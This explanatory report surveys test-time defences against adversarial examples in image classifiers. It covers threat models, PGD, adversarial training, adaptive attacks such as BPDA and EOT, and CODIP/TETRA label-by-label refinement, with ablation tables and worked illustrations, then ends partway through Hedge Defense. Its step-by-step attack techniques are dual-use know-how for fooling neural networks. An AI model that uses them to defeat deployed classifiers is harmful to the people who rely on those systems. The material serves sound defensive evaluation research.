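# Gradient-based input refinement and purification as defences against adversarial examples

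## Adversarial examples and two ways of changing the input before classifying it

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a deep neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is often too small to see. For example, a classifier may output "horse" for an altered photograph of a cat that still looks like a cat to any person. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a changed image x′ whose distance from the original x is small under some stated measure, and to which the classifier gives a label that differs from the true one.

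The best-known defence changes how the classifier learns. Other defences change the input at test time and leave the trained classifier (the base classifier) as it is. Purification, one family of these defences, tries to remove the adversarial change without using any label, usually with a generative model (a network that has learned to produce realistic images). The base classifier then labels the result. The other family, label-by-label refinement, uses the base classifier's gradients to move the image toward each possible label in turn, and returns the label that needed the smallest change.

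### What the attacker may change

A claim of robustness has a definite meaning only under a threat model, which states what the attacker may do and know. The main part of a threat model is a limit, written epsilon (ε), on the size of the change to the input. That size depends on the norm used to measure it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) surveys the usual norms, two of which matter here. The l-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single pixel value changes, however many values change. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

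The most common setting is l-infinity with ε = 8/255. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and classifiers usually receive these numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the original scale, the attacker can therefore change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same limit as 0.031.

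An l2 limit permits a different set of changes. CIFAR-10, the benchmark used to test most of these defences, consists of small photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and stored as 3,072 numbers. Under a common l2 limit of ε = 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each number by only 2.3 steps out of 255, but one who changes a single number can move it by half its range. A change that moves all 3,072 numbers by the l-infinity limit of 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Neither set of changes contains the other, and a defence that holds under one limit can fail under the other.

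The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, which Athalye and colleagues adopt, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and every detail of the defence, but cannot predict the random numbers the defence will draw at test time. They reject any artificial limit on the attacker's computing, so a defence is no more robust because the same attack takes ten seconds on it rather than one. This matters for test-time defences because nearly all of them slow down each prediction, and therefore each attack.

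### How an attack finds the change

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives image x, and L(x, y) for its loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from label y. An attacker who holds an image x with true label y looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where d is the count of numbers in the image. The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. The attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y.

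No formula solves this problem for a deep network, so attackers search, and the gradient guides the search. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every value by ε in that direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and one step of it under an l-infinity limit is

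xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven steps in one direction would move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

This version of PGD is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack picks a particular label c and walks downhill on the loss for that label:

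xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign ∇L(xₜ, c) ).

The targeted form differs from the untargeted one only in the sign and the label. It moves an image toward a chosen label, which can be useful to a defender as well as an attacker. Label-by-label refinement uses this same step, but loosens the limit ε or replaces it with a penalty on distance.

PGD might get stuck at a loss far below the worst case. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack which relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The evidence came from ordinary classifiers, whose gradients an attacker can compute directly. This is not true of a defence that puts a long or random procedure in front of the classifier.

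### Adversarial training and the two accuracies

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is to choose the network's weights θ so as to solve

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights so that the network gives the attacked images their correct labels. The attack must be rerun for every batch because each update changes which perturbations fool the network. Replacing PGD with a one-step attack can fail. In the paper's experiments, a network trained with FGSM at a large epsilon fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

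Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. The wide CIFAR-10 network in that paper reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training it had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy has risen since 2017. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) measured 63.0% at the same epsilon for one of the stronger classifiers they tested.

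Adversarial training protects best against the threat model used in training. In *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against l2 changes of size 0.5. It kept 69.24% accuracy under attacks of that kind and 29.04% under l-infinity attacks with ε = 8/255. This gap explains much of the appeal of test-time defences, which do not require choosing one attack to train against.

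Adversarial training also has a side effect that label-by-label refinement depends on. Following an ordinary network's gradients to raise the score of a target class usually produces a grainy copy of the original picture. With an adversarially trained network, the same procedure adds features that a person recognises as belonging to the target class, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found this property in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, a technique that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They interpreted this as support for the hypothesis that robust networks generally have such gradients, whatever method made them robust.

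### One new image, or one for every label

Purification computes a single new image P(x) and returns

ŷ = f(P(x)).

The function P never sees a candidate label. Label-by-label refinement computes a new image T(x|c) for every label c and returns

ŷ = the label c for which d(x, T(x|c)) is smallest,

where d is a distance between images. With ten classes that means ten transformed images, and with a thousand classes a thousand, unless the method first strikes some labels off the list. The classifier's original verdict f(x) appears nowhere in the second formula. The classifier serves there as a source of gradients, and the comparison of distances makes the decision.

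Purification usually needs a generative model of the kind of image being classified, but the base classifier can be an ordinary one. Defense-GAN, for instance, uses a generative adversarial network (a generator trained in competition with a second network that tries to tell its output from real images), and DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. Label-by-label refinement needs no generative model, further training or access to the training data, but it needs a classifier with meaningful gradients, which in practice has meant an adversarially trained one. Blau and colleagues proposed the method as TETRA, and *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, CODIP.

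Meaningful gradients matter because the transformation has to carry on past the decision boundary, until the image is a convincing member of the class. If T(x|c) were merely the nearest image that the classifier labels c, then for a picture of a cat that an attack had made the classifier label "horse", T(x|horse) would be x itself, at distance zero, and the wrong label would always win. Making the picture into a convincing horse should take a large change, and making it into a convincing cat a small one. There is no reason to expect that ordering in an ordinary classifier, where a small, noise-like change is enough to produce high confidence in any class.

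Natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Both families of defence start from the common view that an attack pushes an image off this manifold. On this view, purification projects the image back by finding a likely image close to x and classifying that. Blau and colleagues treat moving the image toward its true class as another way of projecting it back. Since nobody knows the true class at test time, they try every class, which requires the further assumption that the image moves least when it moves toward the true one.

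The shared assumption is open to doubt because Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold defined by Defense-GAN's own generator. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged. Label-by-label refinement could similarly fail on an image, within the attacker's limit, that has a shorter path to a wrong class than to the right one, and the manifold picture does not rule out such images.

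Croce and colleagues use "input purification" for any defence that optimises the input before the model classifies it, whether the objective comes from a generative model, an auxiliary network or the classifier itself. Their definition covers a method that pushes the image toward the label the classifier already predicts, so it probably covers label-by-label refinement as well. From here on, this report uses "purification" in the narrower sense expressed by f(P(x)), which excludes any procedure guided by a candidate label. "Adaptive" also has two meanings. Croce and colleagues call a defence adaptive if it adjusts its computation to each input, whereas an adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

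### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. An experiment cannot try every change. It runs an attack, counts the images that survive, and credits the classifier with every image on which the attack failed, including those on which a better attack would have succeeded. The measured figure can therefore lie above the true one and never below it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how far the number moves while the network and the epsilon of 8/255 stay the same:

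| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Same design, ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, 1 step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

Anyone who ran only the second attack in the table would have reported that the classifier was nearly invulnerable. Athalye and colleagues later attacked this form of adversarial training with their own methods and measured 47% accuracy, which supports the lowest figure in this case.

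The second and third attacks in the table are transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples against one model and tries them on another. For test-time defences, this usually means attacking the base classifier alone and then feeding the results to the full defence. This takes little compute and is a useful minimum test, but the attack doesn't take the defence into account. In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested AID-purifier, among other defences. It adjusts each image until a second network rates it as unattacked. The base classifier alone had 49.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. With the purifier added, accuracy was 56.0% against transferred attacks, an apparent gain, but 43.8% against an attack on the whole procedure, which is lower than for the base classifier alone.

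AutoAttack is the standard test for fixed classifiers. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD, which set their own step sizes and use different losses, with FAB and Square, the last of which needs only the classifier's output scores and no gradients. All settings are fixed in advance, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If PGD breaks images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and Square breaks images 31 to 50, the robust accuracy is 50%, although neither attack alone brought it below 60%. Croce and colleagues warn that AutoAttack's design does not suit defences that optimise at test time. It also has a practical flaw as a source of transfer attacks, because by default it returns the original image wherever it fails. If the base classifier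 is already robust, most of the transferred images are therefore unaltered.

Attackers have two techniques for repairing the gradients that test-time defences tend to spoil. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) handles steps that have no usable derivative by running the real defence forward and substituting a smooth, similar function only when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues applied it to thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The output jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so its derivative is useless to an attacker. The designers' own attack left 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. When Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass, accuracy fell to zero. For a purifier P, the natural substitute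 is the identity function, because P(x) is close to x. The attack then uses the classifier's gradient at the purified image.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is a way to attack defences that transform the image at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next, so the attack averages the gradients over many draws and steps in the average direction. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the technique for physical objects, where the random element was the viewpoint. Its best-known product, described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), was a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to a defence that randomly rescales and pads each image. The defence had kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' strongest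 attack, and they had called an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

BPDA and EOT are components. An adaptive attack is the whole plan: the attacker studies the finished defence, works out what would make it fail, and optimises for that within the threat model. Against purification the goal is a δ for which f(P(x + δ)) ≠ y, and a combination of BPDA and EOT is often a reasonable start. Against label-by-label refinement, with x′ = x + δ, the goal is a δ for which some wrong label c satisfies

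d(x′, T(x′|c)) < d(x′, T(x′|y)).

This condition does not involve the base classifier's label for x′, so an attack on the base classifier pursues a different objective from the one that would defeat the defence. The identity shortcut does not work here either. If the attack treats T as the identity when it computes gradients, a small movement of x′ moves T(x′|c) by the same amount, so the distance between them does not change and the gradient is exactly zero. The attacker has to differentiate through the refinement steps or find another approximation.

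The choices involved in designing an adaptive attack are hard to standardise. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had all attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

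## Refining an image toward every candidate label

Blau and colleagues posted TETRA in March 2023 and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML later that year. In November 2024 they replaced the text with CODIP, which appeared at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025. The procedure is essentially the same in both.

### The algorithm

CODIP takes a trained classifier f and an image x, which may be clean or attacked. It processes both kinds of image the same way, without checking for an attack. The user sets the step size α, the number of steps M and the penalty weight γ in advance.

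For each label i, the procedure starts with an empty change, T₀ = 0. At every step j it computes the gradient, with respect to the change, of a sum of two terms:

Gⱼ = ∇ [ CE(f(x + Tⱼ), i) + γ‖Tⱼ‖² ].

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to label i. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 6.9 when it is 0.1%, so lowering it makes the image more convincing as a member of class i. The other term is the squared l2 length of the change, which grows as the image moves away from x. The procedure then takes a step of length α downhill:

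Tⱼ₊₁ = Π( Tⱼ − α · Gⱼ / ‖Gⱼ‖ ).

The operator Π is presumably meant to clip the changed image x + T to valid pixel values. The printed formula instead clips the change T itself to between 0 and 1, which would prevent any pixel from getting darker. After M = 30 steps, the procedure records the length dᵢ = ‖T_M‖. After doing this for every label, it returns the label with the smallest dᵢ. A CIFAR-10 image therefore takes ten runs of 30 steps, or 300 gradient computations, whereas the base classifier needs a single forward pass.

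Each run is a targeted PGD attack with two changes. It divides the gradient by its l2 norm instead of taking its sign as the usual l-infinity attack does, and it penalises distance instead of imposing a hard limit ε. The lack of a hard limit distinguishes CODIP from two related defences, Hedge Defense and DRQ, which, according to Blau and colleagues, search only a small neighbourhood of the image and leave the final decision to the classifier.

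### What the step length and the penalty do

The length of the raw cross-entropy gradient varies widely. It is almost zero when the classifier is already sure of label i, and it can be small elsewhere too. If each step were proportional to the gradient, some runs would barely move in thirty steps, and their short distances would reflect only slow progress. Blau and colleagues therefore normalise the gradient so that every step covers the same distance.

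Because the gradient is normalised, it sets only the direction of each step, so the penalty can turn a step but cannot shorten it. At T = 0 the penalty has no gradient, and the cross-entropy alone sets the direction of the first step, which has length α even toward a label that the classifier already favours. From the second step on, the penalty pulls the image back toward x. If the classifier is confident in label i, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero and the second step goes almost straight back. If the image looks nothing like class i, the cross-entropy outweighs the penalty for many steps and the image moves far from x.

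Without the penalty, the run could turn the image into any member of the class. A photograph of a cat could become a photograph of a different cat, and the distance to the true label would then be as large as the distance to any other. With too heavy a penalty, all the runs stay close to x and the differences between them shrink. Blau and colleagues illustrate a moderate penalty with a picture of a lorikeet, a small parrot, and the target label "toucan". Plain targeted PGD alters the whole picture considerably, while their transformation makes part of the wing resemble a toucan and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

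*Supplementary Material for Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) gives more examples, with distances. A picture of a damselfly moved 0.08 toward its own label, 3.03 toward "dragonfly", 12.68 toward "necklace" and 13.78 toward "mixing bowl". A picture of a salt shaker moved 0.46 toward its own label, 3.60 toward "vase" and 11.78 toward "spoonbill". The method depends on this ordering, but both pictures were clean. Attacked images are harder because the classifier initially predicts a wrong label.

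### Perceptually aligned gradients

CODIP depends on perceptually aligned gradients because it can add a toucan's features to a wing only if the classifier's gradient for "toucan" contains something toucan-like.

In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) show the input gradients of two CIFAR-10 classifiers as pictures. The gradients of the ordinarily trained network look like noise, while those of the network trained on 7-step PGD examples loosely resemble the input images. Blau and colleagues credit Tsipras and co-workers with showing in 2018 that adversarially trained classifiers have this property and ordinary ones do not.

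Chan and colleagues also trained a "student" network to imitate the input gradients of a robust "teacher". The student was trained only on unaltered images. It had to classify them correctly, produce input gradients that a third network could not distinguish from the teacher's, and keep its gradient for each image close to the teacher's in l2 distance. The student became robust to l-infinity attacks at ε = 8/255, in some cases nearly as robust as a strong adversarially trained baseline. Changing the gradients therefore changed the robustness, which is better evidence of a link than a correlation between them. The experiment doesn't show that robustness depends on the gradients looking recognisable, because the student also copied their size and other regularities.

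Work on image generation provides a different kind of support. In a known technique, a classifier's gradients steer a diffusion model toward a chosen class. An ordinary classifier can be accurate and still give unreliable guidance, because its gradients also point toward adversarial changes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) therefore uses a robust classifier instead. Ganz and Elad also co-created TETRA, which uses the same generative ability for classification.

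To test whether TETRA needs the property, Blau and colleagues applied it to an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. TETRA lowered the network's clean accuracy from 95.26% to 93.04% and raised its accuracy under each of four AutoAttack threat models from 0.00% to between 1.10% and 1.24%. Comparing distances works well enough on unattacked images even when the gradients look like noise, presumably because the shortest move nearly always leads to the label that the network already predicts. On attacked images the network already predicts the attacker's label, so the shortest move leads there.

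The result shows that TETRA needs a robust classifier. It is weaker evidence that perceptual alignment in particular matters, because the two kinds of network compared differ in both robustness and alignment. Testing a network with only one of these properties would separate their effects, but work by Chan and colleagues suggests that such a network may be hard to build.

### When the shortest move corrects an error

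After a successful attack, the classifier prefers a wrong label. To correct this, CODIP must find a shorter move to a label that the classifier ranks lower. Two small examples show when this can happen. They use invented numbers, and exact minima instead of thirty steps.

*Illustration (a): a linear classifier with two labels.* Let the margin m(x) be positive when the classifier favours label A and negative when it favours B, and let the probability of A be 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The margin is linear in x with a weight vector of length one, so a move of length t in the best direction changes it by exactly t. Take an image with m = 0.5, which the classifier labels A with 62% probability. The move toward A minimises

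ln(1 + e^−(0.5 + t)) + γt²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives 2γt = 1/(1 + e^(0.5 + t)). For B the condition is 2γt = 1/(1 + e^(t − 0.5)). With γ = 0.25 the solutions are about 0.53 for A and 0.83 for B, so the rule returns A, which the classifier had predicted anyway.

The same result holds for any other choice of numbers. As long as the margin favours A, the right-hand side is larger for B than for A at every t. Both right-hand sides fall as t grows while 2γt rises, so the curves for B always cross at a larger t. On a linear two-label classifier, the shortest move therefore always goes to the predicted label, and the procedure gives the same answer as computing f(x) directly but takes more computation. Any gain has to come from curvature in the classifier or from having more labels.

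Refining toward more labels can change the prediction without improving it. Suppose that three labels have scores that change along a line at rates of 1, 0 and −1, and that the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With γ = 5, the exact move toward the first label is about 0.084 long and the move toward the second about 0.009. The rule returns the second label, although the classifier gives the first a higher probability. The second move is short because moving the image hardly raises that label's probability, so the penalty soon outweighs the gain. A short move therefore doesn't always mean that the image is already close to a class.

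*Illustration (b): an attacked image near a bend.* Here the classifier has two labels and a curved margin. The attacked image sits at 0 on a line, where the margin in favour of its true label is −0.2, so the classifier is wrong. The margin rises by 2 per unit of distance in one direction and falls by 0.1 per unit in the other. An attack that has only just pushed the image across the boundary might leave it in such a place, where a short move in the steep direction restores the true label and moving the other way never makes the wrong label very convincing.

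The move toward the true label solves γt = 1/(1 + e^(2t − 0.2)), and the move toward the wrong label solves 20γt = 1/(1 + e^(0.2 + 0.1t)). The penalty weight decides the outcome:

| γ | Move to true label | Its final probability | Move to wrong label | Its final probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.0 | 99.7% | 10.8 | 78% | Error corrected |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.09 | 55% | Error stands |

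With a light penalty, both runs continue until the image is a fairly convincing example of the target class, and the true class is much easier to reach. With a heavy penalty, the run toward the wrong label stops almost immediately because the gradient is too small to outweigh the penalty, and the rule chooses that label because its move is shorter. The chosen label changes at a γ of about 0.01, where both moves are about 2.05 long.

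One geometric explanation for why robust classifiers matter to the method is that the correction requires the loss to fall quickly toward the true class and slowly toward the wrong one. In an ordinary network, the loss usually falls quickly toward the wrong class too, so this difference disappears.

The same curve can also lead to an error. Suppose the image had been clean and the classifier's label at 0 had been correct. The two moves would have the same lengths, so with γ = 0.001 the rule would replace the correct label with a wrong one. Because the lengths don't distinguish the two cases, we should expect some loss of clean accuracy wherever the method can correct errors.

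### How thirty fixed steps depart from the minimum

The actual algorithm takes M steps of size α instead of solving for the minimum, so it can move an image by at most M × α, which is 3.0 for thirty steps of 0.1. In illustration (b) with γ = 0.001, the two runs would tie at 3.0, because the run toward the wrong label would use up its steps long before reaching 10.8. With thirty steps of 0.5, the runs would end at 3.0 and 11.0, restoring the right answer.

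A run with steps of constant length also cannot settle at the minimum. It repeatedly overshoots and turns back, so the recorded distance is accurate only to within about a step. With γ = 0.25 and steps of 0.1, the run toward the wrong label in illustration (b) alternates between 0.1 and 0, and is at exactly 0 after thirty steps.

Both effects seem to appear in the ablations (experiments that vary one component at a time) that Blau and colleagues ran on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against l-infinity changes of 8/255. They generated the attacked images by running AutoAttack on the base classifier alone. Because these are transfer attacks, the figures are useful for comparing settings but don't establish the defence's true robustness.

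| Steps M | Step size α | γ | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier alone | – | – | 87.33% | 60.77% | 35.01% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 300 | 70.28% | 61.67% | 49.21% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 300 | 82.96% | 65.40% | 52.74% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 300 | 84.86% | 66.96% | 53.32% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 300 | 84.88% | 67.01% | 53.34% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 300 | 82.14% | 67.85% | 52.25% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 300 | 73.78% | 63.78% | 47.10% |
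| 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 34.01% | 33.84% | 41.65% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 100 | 81.33% | 67.13% | 57.05% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 79.47% | 63.63% | 42.41% |

Ten steps of 0.1 can move the image by up to 1.0, thirty steps of 0.05 by up to 1.5, and thirty steps of 0.1 by up to 3.0. Clean accuracy rises in that order and then levels off, with seventy more steps adding only 0.02 points. Steps of 1.0 reach far enough but are too coarse, and clean accuracy falls by 11 points. The method works well over a broad middle range of penalties, though no value is best throughout. γ = 300 gives the highest clean accuracy, while γ = 100 does better against the larger l2 attack. At γ = 10 the method gets two out of three clean images wrong, presumably because the runs toward most labels go as far as their steps allow, so the distances can no longer be used to rank the labels.

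The published values of γ run from 100 to 6,000, depending on the classifier and dataset, and cannot be compared with those in the illustrations. They are also hard to reconcile with the printed formula. At an exact minimum, away from the clipping limits, the gradients of the penalty and the cross-entropy cancel, so 2γ‖T‖ equals the length of the cross-entropy gradient. With γ = 300, a move of length 1 would need a gradient of length 600, which seems too large for a network trained so that small changes have little effect on its loss. One possible explanation is that the program averages the squared changes over the image's 3,072 numbers instead of adding them up. The effective weight would then be about 0.1, and a gradient of length 0.2 would be enough. The penalty also differs by a factor of two between the two versions of the paper, because Blau and colleagues wrote it as (γ/2)‖T‖² in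 2023. Both versions list γ = 300 and identical accuracies for this classifier, so at most one of the two formulas can match the program.

The steps are much longer on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The 2023 version lists a step size of either 1.0 or 6.0 for each ImageNet classifier. If the damselfly picture went through similar settings, its final distance of 0.08 from the original is less than a tenth of a single step, so the later steps must have undone the earlier ones almost exactly. The procedure should behave this way for the true label of a clean image. This also means that the recorded distance is better understood as the result of a particular sequence of steps than as a measurement of how far away a class lies.

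### Other ways to measure the move

The penalty inside each run uses the l2 norm, but the final comparison could use another distance. Blau and colleagues tried the l1 norm and LPIPS on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. The l1 norm sums the absolute changes to each value. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to two images and is meant to track how different the images look to a person. LPIPS seems the natural choice, since the method assumes that moving an image to a wrong class changes what it shows.

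They concluded that l2 performs best, but their results are mixed. On the l-infinity-trained classifier used in the ablations above, l2 gave 84.86% clean accuracy against 80.97% for LPIPS, and the two differed by less than half a point under l-infinity attacks at 8/255. Under l2 attacks of size 1.0, LPIPS gave 59.25% accuracy against 53.32% for l2. On the largest of the four classifiers, LPIPS beat l2 by more than nine points under the same attack.

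Two details make the comparison hard to use. First, the l1 and LPIPS rows agree to the hundredth of a percentage point in 17 of 20 entries. This is very unlikely for two such different measures on 10,000 test images, and it looks like a transcription error. The later supplement by Blau and colleagues omits the l1 rows and lists the settings for the remaining ones. Second, the LPIPS run used steps of 1.5 and γ = 400, while the l2 run used steps of 0.1 and γ = 300, so the difference in accuracy may have little to do with the distance measure. It is still unclear whether a perceptual distance would work better for the method.

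### Keeping only the likeliest labels

For an ImageNet image, the full procedure would take 30,000 gradient computations. Blau and colleagues therefore proposed a faster version, called FETRA in 2023 and CODIP Top-k in the published paper. The base classifier ranks the labels by probability, and only the top k go through the same comparison of distances. Using k = 20 for ImageNet cuts the number of runs by a factor of fifty.

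Pruning also brings the classifier's opinion back into the decision. At k = 1 the method returns the base classifier's label, and at the other extreme the ranking plays no part. The supplement's ablation on the same CIFAR-10 classifier shows the range between:

| Labels kept | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base classifier) | 87.33% | 60.77% | 35.01% |
| 2 | 86.37% | 66.45% | 49.67% |
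| 5 | 85.79% | 67.12% | 53.30% |
| 10 (all) | 84.86% | 66.96% | 53.32% |

Keeping only two candidate labels gives 5.7 of the 6.2 points that the full method gains under the l-infinity attack, and 14.7 of 18.3 under the l2 attack. The classifier therefore probably ranked the true label second in most of the errors that the method corrects. This is expected with AutoAttack, which stops once a wrong label ranks first and does not need to push the true label further down.

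On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, keeping ten labels beat keeping all of them by about 0.7 points on average under attack and by more than 2.5 points on clean images. Blau and colleagues attribute this to removing noise from irrelevant classes. The three-label illustration above shows one way such noise could arise: an implausible label wins because following its gradient barely changes the image.

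Pruning the candidates to the top k labels creates a new weakness, because the method cannot return the true label if it falls outside the top k. An attacker who knows about the pruning can try to push the true label out, and Blau and colleagues built an attack to test how well this works. Their attack, ranking projected gradient descent (RPGD), keeps the steps of PGD but replaces the loss with one that grows as the true label falls in the ranking. Because ranks change in whole-number jumps and have no useful gradient, they used a smooth approximation of sorting.

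They compared RPGD with ordinary PGD on an ImageNet classifier trained against l2 changes of size 3.0, and counted how often the true label stayed in the top k. Each attack was better at its own goal, with PGD removing the true label more often when k was small and RPGD removing it more often, by up to 5 percentage points, when k was large. At k = 20, the true label stayed in the top 20 for roughly 60% of attacked images, and RPGD lowered this figure by 2.5 points compared with PGD. They judged this loss small next to FETRA's accuracy gains on ImageNet, which they reported as 9 to 26 points, although their results table also includes two gains of only about 4.

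Subtracting the 2.5 points from FETRA's gains is not a safe way to estimate what remains of them under RPGD, because RPGD targeted the base classifier's ranking and the 2.5 points measure only that ranking. Measuring FETRA's accuracy against RPGD would require running the distance comparison on the RPGD images, where the true label may remain a candidate in fifteenth place but be much further away than it was in second. The 2.5 points also come from a single classifier, while the gains come from four. An attacker could also leave the true label in the top k and shorten the move toward some wrong label, which RPGD does not attempt.

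For the published version, Blau and colleagues used an existing top-k attack from *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-Box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022). Zhang and colleagues measure an attack's strength by how far down the ranking it pushes the true class, whereas the usual measure is only whether the top label changed. They found that attacks that are stronger by their measure also transfer better to other models, contrary to a common belief that simple one-step attacks transfer best. A label that an attack has pushed far down one classifier's ranking is therefore likely to be far down another's, so an attacker may be able to defeat pruning without access to the classifier that does the ranking.

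## Other gradient-based defences and how they fared under adaptive attack

CODIP moves an image toward each label and chooses a label by comparing the moves. Two defences from 2021 take similar gradient steps, but they pass the altered image back to the classifier and return the label it predicts. Hedge Defense raises the loss for all labels at once, while the anti-adversary layer lowers the loss for the label the classifier already predicts.

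### Hedge Defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) developed Hedge Defense, described in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, after finding that adding small random noise to adversarial examples made adversarially trained classifiers label some of them correctly again. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, noise cut the success rate of the Square attack from 40.55% to 32.21%. It had little effect on PGD, so they looked for a more effective perturbation.

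Given an image x, which may be clean or attacked, Hedge Defense solves

maximise Σ_c CE(f(x + δ), c) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_d in the l-infinity norm,

and returns the classifier's label for x + δ. The limit ε_d is 8/255, the same as the attacker's. The search starts at a random point within the limit and takes 20 PGD steps of 4/255.

Raising the loss for every label at once may sound contradictory, since the probabilities must add up to one. But the sum is smallest when all labels are equally likely, and it grows as the output becomes more lopsided. With ten labels at 10% each, the sum is about 23.0. With one label at 91% and nine at 1%, it is about 41.5. In general, for C labels,

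Σ_c CE(f(x), c) = C · KL(u ‖ f(x)) + C · ln C,

where u gives every label the same probability and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Hedge Defense therefore looks for a nearby image on which the classifier is far from undecided. No label has a special role in the objective, so the method is a form of purification that uses the classifier's own gradients and needs no generative model.

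Wu and colleagues argue that the search tends to lead to the correct label rather than a confident wrong one because adversarial training flattens the loss around the true label and leaves it steep around the false ones. The false labels then dominate the summed gradient, and the search pushes the image away from them. As evidence, they attacked the wrong predictions on 2,908 images for which PGD had fooled the TRADES classifier. Nearly all the predictions changed, and 66% of the images returned to their correct labels. The same attack changed the predictions for only 2,551 of the 5,584 images that had survived PGD. Part of this contrast comes from selection, because the second group had already resisted one attack.

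They also give a worked example with two labels on a line, though it does not quite describe their algorithm. The true boundary is at 0, but the classifier puts it at, say, 3. An image at 10 belongs to the right-hand class. An attack with a limit of 8 moves it to 2, where the classifier mislabels it. Near 2, moving right raises the true label's score slightly and lowers the false label's score steeply, so the combined score falls. A defensive move of 8 to lower the combined score therefore takes the image back to 10.

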